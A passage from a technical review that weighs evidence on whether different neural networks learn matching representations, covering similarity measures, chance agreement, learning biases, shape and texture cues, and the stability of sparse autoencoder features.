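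Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an example in which agreement between networks depends on the learner's bias. They studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input into a short vector and reconstructs the input from it. Any invertible linear transformation of the short vector can be undone in the reconstruction step, so no amount of data can determine which version the network will learn. When they trained such networks by plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours or distances at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs did with unlimited data. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Huh and colleagues list as a source of simplicity bias, pairs of runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more training examples.

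More realistic networks depended less on the weight decay penalty. Shi and colleagues had predicted that image classifiers trained without it would not agree reliably on neighbours, but with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs did. The training objective mattered more. When they trained image networks on 500,000 images with two different contrastive objectives, all 64 pairs with one network from each objective failed the test of agreement on neighbours. These networks were small, but the result is a problem for a hypothesis that implies the objective should eventually not matter.

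### Chance agreement in large networks

The main evidence for convergence is that networks' representations agree more as the networks improve. But better networks also tend to be larger, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can raise similarity scores.

Width, the number of dimensions in a layer, is one reason unrelated networks can appear similar. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly all at right angles to each other. Each item is then similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to everything else, so any two tables of similarities look alike. For random vectors with as many dimensions as there are items, CKA is about 0.5. Mutual nearest neighbours largely avoids this problem because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

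The other cause is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models should match, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Michell's argument about the Pleiades had a similar weakness, since he chose his pattern after seeing the sky.

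Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each image was paired with a random caption, and repeating the whole search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took a threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models come to share local neighbourhoods but not an overall arrangement, and that this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

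Shi and colleagues replied that the correction itself may have removed the CKA trend. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that really match. If their chance score rises faster with model size than the real score does, the correction can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families they tested. It therefore remains unclear whether the overall arrangement also converges.

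Their results are also a reason for caution about any of these trends. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step and compared middle layers, the trend in the BLOOMZ family reversed for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours. Each family contains only a few models, which makes extreme correlations more likely, but a trend that changes direction with a routine preprocessing choice is not very reliable.

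### Larger collections of images

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, asked whether nearest neighbours in vision and language models still match when there are more candidates. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be another vehicle because nothing is closer. Among millions, the two models may choose different but reasonable neighbours, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption naming the same model of car for the language model.

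The researchers kept the original 1,024 images and captions but looked for their neighbours in larger collections. With ten neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. With only the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicate images that the researchers had failed to remove.

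Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood. Ten neighbours were also about 1% of the original set. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that what Gröger and colleagues called local agreement was agreement about broad categories.

Part of the fall is due to scale. Shi and colleagues point out that an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger collection, so the score depends on finer distinctions. However, two models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test. Shi and colleagues found a similar difference in their own experiments. Each time they doubled the number of images, agreement fell by about a third between vision and language models but by about 14% between vision models. It hardly fell between language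 models that differed only in their random seeds.

A defender of the hypothesis could also point out that chance agreement falls even faster. With ten neighbours, 0.135 is about 14 times the chance level for 1,024 items, but 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million. (Koepke and colleagues put the second figure at about 800, which fits a collection of one million.) They answer that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a score of about 1% can't count as convergence, however far above chance it is. Both points are right, so the models clearly share something but are a long way from sharing a single representation.

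The link between ability and agreement also weakened. Among a million images, better language models no longer agreed more with a vision model about the ten nearest neighbours, though they still agreed more about the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 items. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend Huh and colleagues found predicted the new models' agreement less accurately than guessing their average would. When they used tests closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued. They used the same vision models throughout, so better ones might still raise the scores.

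### Neighbours, distances and directions

According to the derivation, models should agree on every similarity, and therefore on both distances and neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested distances and neighbours separately. They first measured the share of neighbours that two models have in common. They then used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted how many links two models' trees share. Both scores rose with model size, even after the correction for chance. The researchers concluded that the shared structure extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

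They then required the lengths of the shared links to match too. One rule discounted a link by about 60% if its relative length differed by 10% between the models, which left only 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score. Stricter rules removed most of the rest and flattened the trend with model size.

The result on distances is more convincing than the one on trees. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their comparison of vision and language models, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were of this kind, so the tree score mostly repeats the score for single nearest neighbours. The remaining shared links were usually more numerous than chance would predict, but they showed no clear trend with model size.

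Shang and colleagues defended the hypothesis by measuring whether the step from one item to another points the same way in two models. Averaging many examples of each concept, such as "dog" or "cat", raised the average cosine from 0.31 to 0.49 for a vision model and a language model, and from 0.45 to 0.73 for two vision models.

They suggest that this agreement on single items comes from agreement on concepts. Within a model, the step from a general concept such as "mammal" to a specific one such as "dog" is roughly at right angles to the general concept. Across models, these steps point in similar directions. If each photograph or sentence is a mixture of concepts, the steps between items should also be similar across models, but noisier.

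These results are good evidence that models share some structure, partly because Shang and colleagues aligned the models using only a rotation or reflection. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains that agreement can become almost automatic if any linear transformation is allowed. For instance, when a model's vectors for 1,024 items are linearly independent, some linear transformation will turn them into any other 1,024 vectors.

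But a cosine of 0.49 means an average angle of about 61 degrees. Shang and colleagues also didn't test mutual nearest neighbours or CKA on the same models, so their results don't refute the earlier criticisms. Averaging the examples of a concept removes the differences between them, such as those between one dog and another. Koepke and colleagues found that image and text models disagree on this kind of detail.

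### Agreement on broad categories

The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that image and text models arrange broad categories in similar ways. Koepke and colleagues examined this on ImageNet photographs with computer-written captions, using two measures of similarity. CKA depends mostly on the few largest differences among the items, while the rank correlation between two models' lists of distances also reflects finer differences. Image and text models reached 83–92% of the CKA between two vision models, but only 51–58% of the rank correlation.

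With only the three main directions of variation in each model, the rank correlation between image and text models was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Longer captions helped up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words and then made little further difference, so missing information can't fully explain the gap.

Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the rank correlation between image and text models was 77–85% of that between vision models, a higher share than for the collection as a whole. This suggests that "coarse agreement, fine disagreement" is too simple a summary.

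Evidence supports the data explanation for broad categories. The two kinds of model learn from very different inputs, and untrained networks show almost no agreement in direction. But some of the shared structure may come from what people choose to photograph and describe, and the models still learn in many of the same ways.

The evidence from images and text doesn't extend to features like the curve detector. Shang and colleagues found that language models agree with the deep layers of vision models, which represent objects and scenes, but not with the early layers, which represent edges and textures. The evidence also doesn't cover the finer details on which vision models agree with each other, or language models with each other. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered the captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. Those models learned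 from similar text, but they also have similar architectures and were all trained to predict the next word, so either shared data or shared biases could explain the match.

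## The argument that networks share ways of learning

Most networks are more alike as learners than their designs suggest, and the bias explanation builds on that likeness. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Networks that look different learn in much the same way. Nearly all of them use gradient descent, process their input in layers and prefer solutions that are simple or easy to learn.
2. Training data leave a network's features open. Many different sets of features would fit the same examples equally well.
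3. Networks that learn in the same way settle on the same set.
4. So their features match because they learn alike, and a network that learned differently from the same data would have different features.

The use of gradient descent and layers is plain from the networks' code. Everything else in the argument needs evidence.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of networks that produce the same output in different ways. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning that pixel's colour. Recording one unit's activation at every pixel also gives a picture, which shows exactly what that unit does.

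One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated those pictures to make the next batch. Visitors didn't need a goal in mind, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

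The networks have little in common internally. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained one, none of the 12 layers before the output represents the two sides as mirror images. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can stretch the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it only distorts the picture.

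A feature can be a direction, meaning a combination of units, rather than a single unit, so the trained network might have had tidy features that weren't visible in individual units. Kumar and colleagues found the same disorder when they looked at other combinations of units and when they changed the weights in random directions.

Both networks could have learned the skull's symmetry, but only the evolved one built its features around it. So the data didn't determine the features, and a different way of learning produced different ones. However, the comparison doesn't show that networks with the same way of learning agree, because Kumar and colleagues compared an evolved network with a trained one, not trained networks with each other. The trained network's features were also a disorderly patchwork, which one would hardly expect several networks to share.

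The two networks also had different histories. The evolved network's ancestors produced other pictures, which people chose because they liked them. Those choices are a kind of data that the trained network never received. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images chose the pictures. In one resulting skull network, most changes to the weights still left something like a skull, but changing any single weight did not neatly open the mouth or close an eye. Evolution may therefore explain some of the order, and human taste may explain the rest.

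Later experiments suggest that gradient descent isn't the only cause of the disorder. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, gave the remaining connections random weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of its units became symmetric. In other networks, they varied the number of layers and measured what share of the weights they could disturb without making the picture unrecognisable. That share peaked at a particular depth, which differed from picture to picture.

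*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) kept gradient descent but changed the objective. It added a second network that tried to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first, and penalised the first network when the second failed. A network trained with this penalty drew almost the same butterfly as one trained without it, but its internal patterns were more regular. Features can therefore depend on the search method, the wiring and the objective even when the output hardly changes.

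### Why easy features dominate

If networks do settle on the same features, a preference for easy ones could be the reason. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this preference by giving a small network 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and training it to report two properties of them:

$$f_{\text{easy}}=A,\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

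The easy property is the value of one input. The hard one is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each property had its own output, so the task required both equally, and the network learned to compute both perfectly on new examples.

The researchers measured how strongly the network represented each feature by the share of its activity that the feature explains:

$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\hat\phi_f(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

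Here $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for input $x$, minus the average vector, and $\hat\phi_f(x)$ is the best linear prediction of $\phi(x)$ from the value of feature $f$ alone. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

The order of learning is part of the reason. The network learns the easy feature almost at once but the hard one later, because the hard one has no partial solution to build on. If the inputs are random, knowing three of the four still leaves each answer equally likely. Features that a network learns first tend to take up more of its activity, and the easy feature's share kept growing while the network was learning the hard one. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two but didn't close it.

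The rest of the reason is that a hard feature has several solutions that look different inside. A simpler case is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network might compute "at least one" and "not both" and then combine them. Another might compute "only X" and "only Y":

| X, Y | Correct answer | Network 1: at least one, not both | Network 2: only X, only Y |
|---|---|---|---|
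| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Network 1 gives the two middle rows the same internal vector, and Network 2 gives the top and bottom rows the same vector. Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn one representation into the other. The CKA between them is only 0.2, even though both networks always give the right answer. In the original experiment, the gap between the easy and hard features disappeared when the researchers taught the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs.

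Lampinen and colleagues show that networks trained only on hard tasks can score as more similar to networks trained on easier tasks than to other networks trained on the same hard tasks. They suggest that separately trained systems that seem to converge may mostly be converging on the easiest features, but they also allow that convergence may reflect real limits on which solutions are efficient or learnable.

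Every network in the experiment learned both features, and the bias affected only how strongly and how consistently they appeared. This supports a weaker claim than the bias argument requires. A bias can determine which feature a network relies on when several predict the right answer equally well, but that wasn't the situation here.

A strong feature is not always evidence of a bias in the learner. Lampinen and colleagues found that making a feature more common in the training data also strengthened it. The preference for easy features appeared in plain networks, convolutional networks and transformers, but some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task weakened or reversed it. Some features may also be hard for any learner. The odd-or-even feature, for example, requires a larger network, more examples and more training steps. If nearly every possible learner shares a bias, the bias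 explanation is hard to distinguish from the claim that any competent learner would find the same features.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that convolutional networks and transformers "share similar inductive biases" despite their very different architectures. The two reach about the same accuracy on images when engineers match their computing power, data and training recipe. The similarity is more striking in diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing random noise. Convolutional and transformer versions produce nearly identical images when they start from the same noise.

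The matching images are better evidence than equal accuracy, which is weak evidence because the two skull networks were also equally accurate. A diffusion model that fitted a finite training set perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so networks that make the same new images must be going beyond their data in the same way. A shared bias could explain this, and the review cites work that predicts the models' output well by assuming a bias toward local patterns and geometric structure. But the data could also explain it, since both networks may have come close to the real distribution of photographs. Matching images also don't show that the networks' internal features match.

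The review also cites a proof that gradient descent makes separately trained deep linear networks converge on similar representations. These networks leave out the step that turns negative totals into zero, so it is unclear how far the proof applies to ordinary ones. In realistic networks, according to the review, the similarity may ultimately come from structure in the data.

### Similarity before training

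If architecture alone made networks similar, they should be similar before training. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding*, as part of a study of 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the models' activations at the end of each problem. Most of their averages cover the 91 pairs formed by 14 of the models.

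Versions of these models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

The 0.612 score is hard to reconcile with the paper's other scores for trained models. Their average CKA was 0.830 on problems most of them solved, 0.897 on problems most of them failed, and 0.944 in the middle layers. If 0.944 is the right comparison, training made the models more alike. The scores may differ because they cover different layers, but then the conclusion about training depends on which layers are compared.

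The chance agreement that Gröger and colleagues found in wide layers is a problem here too. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors with $p$ dimensions each, CKA comes to about

$$\frac{p}{p+n}$$

A language model with 7 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 dimensions in each layer. With 800 problems, the chance level for unrelated vectors is therefore 4,000/(4,000 + 800), or 0.83. Training often concentrates a network's activity in fewer dimensions, which would lower this chance level, so some of the drop from 0.864 to 0.612 may reflect the lower chance level rather than the models becoming less similar.

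Usama and Chang acknowledge the issue and reply that they centred the activations and checked the result with mutual nearest neighbours. Centring doesn't help because CKA already includes it, but the nearest-neighbour check does. With five neighbours and 800 problems, chance agreement is below 0.01, yet the untrained models scored 0.592 and the trained ones 0.435. The untrained models therefore did arrange the problems in similar ways.

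They could do so without having a single feature in common. In a wide layer with random weights, the similarity of two inputs is an average over thousands of random units, and by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}a_k(x_i)\,a_k(x_j)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[a_w(x_i)\,a_w(x_j)\big]$$

The left side averages over the $p$ units in one network. The right side averages over every unit that random weights $w$ could produce, so it depends only on the inputs and the architecture. Two such networks therefore have nearly the same table of similarities even if none of their units match, just as two large polls can give the same result without asking the same people. The similarities that the untrained language models shared probably came from the mathematics problems themselves, which resemble each other in wording and format.

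Random weights can preserve simple properties of the input. Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. But that feature was one of the inputs, whereas a network has to construct a dog-head detector from many pixels. Untrained networks show little similarity on other measures. Shang and colleagues found almost no agreement in direction between them, and untrained vision models score near zero when researchers compare object features. Comparing untrained networks also can't reveal a bias that acts only during learning.

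Usama and Chang also report that trained models have similar representations while they process a problem but not while they produce an answer. To separate the two stages, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They assigned the layers before the first one where the classifier beat chance to the processing stage. The average CKA was 0.875 in those layers and 0.274 in the later ones.

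The early agreement fits either explanation, because the models all received the same problems and process text in similar ways. The boundary is also doubtful, because a classifier might beat chance by detecting that a problem looks difficult, long before the model has settled on an answer. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse to 0.274.

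Models were generally more alike on problems that most of them failed, but in mathematics they were more alike on problems that most of them solved, with a CKA of 0.89 against 0.76. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models end up using similar ones. If they are right, the task itself limits the possible solutions, which leaves less of the similarity for a shared bias to explain.

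### Texture and shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported tests with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks mostly used texture. Many researchers took this as a built-in bias of convolutional networks, but *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts that such networks relied more on shape after training on a version of ImageNet with randomised textures.

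Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test. The "texture" often included pieces of the object's outline and filled the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards choosing by shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt local shape, smoothed fine detail to reduce texture, and converted images to grey to remove colour. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on the same images. The table gives the percentage of normal accuracy that remained:

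| Observer | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50 (convolutional), basic training | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT (transformer) | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 76 | 95 | 98 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 22 | 76 | 86 |

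None of these networks depended mainly on texture. The two ResNet50 networks have the same architecture, so their training must explain the difference between 28% and 62%. With modern training, ResNet50 did about as well as the transformer. Modern training combines altered images, which count as data, with changes to the learning procedure, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data from the effect of procedure. Some of the alterations also resemble shuffled squares, so training on them may have given the network practice for the test. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 still depended heavily on local shape, so architecture or capacity may matter as well.

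The data have a clearer effect. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on different kinds of images. Those trained on ordinary photographs relied most on shape, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. These differences make sense because colour can be important in diagnosis and a field looks much the same wherever its edges are. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) introduces another revised test and finds that training aimed at shape consistently increases networks' preference for shape. More accurate models tend to use both shape and texture.

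### Gestalt effects in networks

The rules that explain star groups are among the Gestalt effects, which include closure (completing a shape with gaps in it) and grouping by nearness or similarity. Earlier studies found some of these effects in networks, but the results varied with the architecture, the images and how researchers measured the effects.

In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of photographs. They showed one of these networks, a transformer, the discs with missing pieces that make people see a triangle. Part of the network separated the triangle from its background, but only when the discs lined up. The network's activations were also similar all along a dotted curve, including the gaps, and across squares that were close together.

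A convolutional network trained to fill in missing patches also separated objects from their backgrounds in photographs, so this effect doesn't require a transformer. The training objective seems to matter more than the architecture, since further training on classification made networks worse at noticing when the parts of an image were in the wrong places.

Much of this evidence consists of individual illustrations, and the evidence for proximity is a display of squares. Researchers could make a closer comparison with star groups by having a network pick groups out of a field of dots that differ in brightness, then checking its groups against the ones people choose.

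*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) tests more directly where the closure effect comes from. Li, Lin and colleagues took two copies of a trained masked autoencoder and gave each 500 more passes through 100,000 images. One copy received photographs, and the other received scrambled versions that preserved much of the texture but broke up the objects.

The researchers then hid parts of 20 figures with implied edges, some straight and some curved, and compared the edges each copy drew with the expected ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and misplaced edges, the copy trained on photographs scored 0.516 and the other 0.263. When they hid one arm of a cross, the copy trained on photographs tended to restore the arm, while the other closed the gap with a straight line.

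The two copies had the same architecture, objective and starting weights, so the difference came from the images. This supports the data explanation and fits the idea that human grouping rules come from ordinary scenes. But both copies had already learned from photographs, so the experiment shows that new data can weaken the effect, but not how the effect first arose. There was only one training run with each set of images. The copy trained on scrambled images also drew edges less than a third as strong, so its low score may partly reflect fainter drawing in general.

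Even networks that complete shapes may not see them as people do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on closure and similarity, using people's answers from earlier studies. For closure, the models had to identify objects from 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four were about as consistent with people in which images they got wrong as people were with one another. Doing well on one grouping task was also a poor predictor of how human-like a model was on another.

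Masked autoencoders were among the models whose mistakes on silhouettes least resembled people's, although they provide the best evidence for closure in the other two studies. The tasks differ, since recognising a filled silhouette doesn't require completing a missing edge. Athreya and Malladi conclude that the training objective determines which kinds of grouping become human-like. Their comparison can't fully isolate the objective, because models with different objectives are often trained on different data too. For example, CLIP's mistakes on silhouettes were close to people's, but it may have learned from its captions which shapes people name.

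## How far the measuring tool creates the features it finds

The data explanation and the bias explanation both assume that the features researchers find are really in the networks. A third explanation is that the features match because researchers extracted them from every network with the same tool, which tends to find features of a certain kind. The mesosome, a structure biologists saw in bacteria, illustrates the risk, because it probably came from the way they prepared their samples.

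### Single neurons

When the features are individual neurons, the measuring tool can create little, because researchers read each neuron's activation directly from the network and only have to decide which neurons to pair. Li and colleagues used two pairing methods. One matched each neuron with its most highly correlated neuron in the other network, even if several neurons shared the same match. The other found the best overall pairing in which no two neurons shared a match. A neuron whose correlation fell sharply under the second method had no counterpart of its own.

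Few neurons in language models have such counterparts. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–5% of neurons recurred across the five GPT-2 models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) paired each number in the activation vectors of four language models with the best-correlated number in another model, and the median correlation was only 0.14.

The models may still have many features in common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. If so, each neuron contributes to many features, and two networks can share features without having any matching neurons. But a layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a procedure for choosing among them, and the directions they find may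 depend on which one they use.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual procedure is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations using a large dictionary of features. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run text through the language model and record the activation vector $h$ of one layer at each token (a word or piece of a word).

2. An encoder turns $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, with one entry for each dictionary feature:

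$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})$$

   The function $\sigma$ removes negative values, and in some designs it also sets all but the largest entries to zero.

3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the directions $d_j$ of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make this loss small:

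$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

   The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

5. Researchers look at the text that activates each feature and describe what it has in common. Often a language model writes the description, and a test measures how well it predicts where the feature will be active.

A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features to describe the 2,304-number vectors in one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

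The method assumes that the model's features are directions that add together and that only a few are active at once, but either assumption could be false. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that dictionary features active on more than 10% of tokens, and sometimes more than 50%, reflect real computation. Some of them track a token's position in the text, which is information a model might need all the time. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) points out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare either.

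### A grouping rule for activations

The penalty can determine what counts as a feature. Suppose a layer has two units that are often equally active, so that $h=(1,1)$. A dictionary could rebuild this vector exactly from two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each with a strength of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. It could also rebuild it exactly from a single feature that points halfway between them, with a strength of $\sqrt2$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The lower penalty favours the single feature. If the units stood for "red" and "square" and the training text contained many red squares, the autoencoder might learn one feature for red squares, even if the model computed colour and shape separately.

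Kemp and colleagues' constellation model joins bright stars that are close together, whether or not they are physically connected. Similarly, the autoencoder joins activity that often occurs together, whether or not it functions as a unit in the network. The number of lines in the constellation model determined whether Orion's Belt was its own group or part of Orion. Dictionary size has a similar effect, because a larger dictionary may replace a general feature with several specific ones. Ognev and colleagues, for instance, found two separate features for the word "United". Other tools, such as the nonnegative decomposition that Mahner and colleagues used on vision models, have their own rules.

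A tool that applies the same rule to unrelated networks will not produce matching features unless the networks also have something in common for it to work on. They usually do, because researchers give them the same text.

### Changing only the random seed

If the features a sparse autoencoder finds depended only on the model it is trained on, two autoencoders trained on the same model would find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one-to-one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine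 similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same model shared only 42% of their features. When they trained nine, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

The language model was the same in every run, so these differences come from the tool. Many of the unmatched features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses.

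*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the other 95. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's result, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

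The result depended heavily on the autoencoder's design. In the table, stable features are those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and unstable features are those that did so in at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Design | Features active at once | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
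| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The design with the penalty from the loss function above was the most consistent, but it reproduced the activations worst, so we can't take consistency as a sign of accuracy. An autoencoder with a strong enough bias would find the same features in every run even if they described the model badly. Changing the seed reveals which features depend on the seed, but not which ones depend on a bias that every run shares.

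### What the unstable features are

In GPT-2, unstable features mattered less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of features from the reconstruction. Removing stable features worsened the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, and it also hurt the model's next-token predictions more. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often corresponded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

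Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. If a model uses a plane within its activation space, any two directions at right angles in that plane describe it equally well, and each autoencoder training run may find a different pair. They demonstrated this with artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

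The evidence from GPT-2 itself is less clear-cut. The unstable features together occupied a region with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two regions that each fill 60% of a space would overlap a great deal by chance, so finding similar regions in different runs is weaker evidence than repeatedly finding the same plane in 32 dimensions. The region found in one run described the unstable features of another run nearly as well as that run's own region did. This supports the argument, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument may not account for every unstable feature.

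### More data and crowded features

More training data helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The reconstructions were already close to the reference's with these amounts of data, so an autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately long before its features stabilise.

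Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two autoencoders will end up with the same features, given enough data, under four conditions:

- They have the same objective.
- The loss on their training samples approaches the loss on all possible data.
- Training comes close to the best solution for its sample.
- All the best solutions contain the same features.

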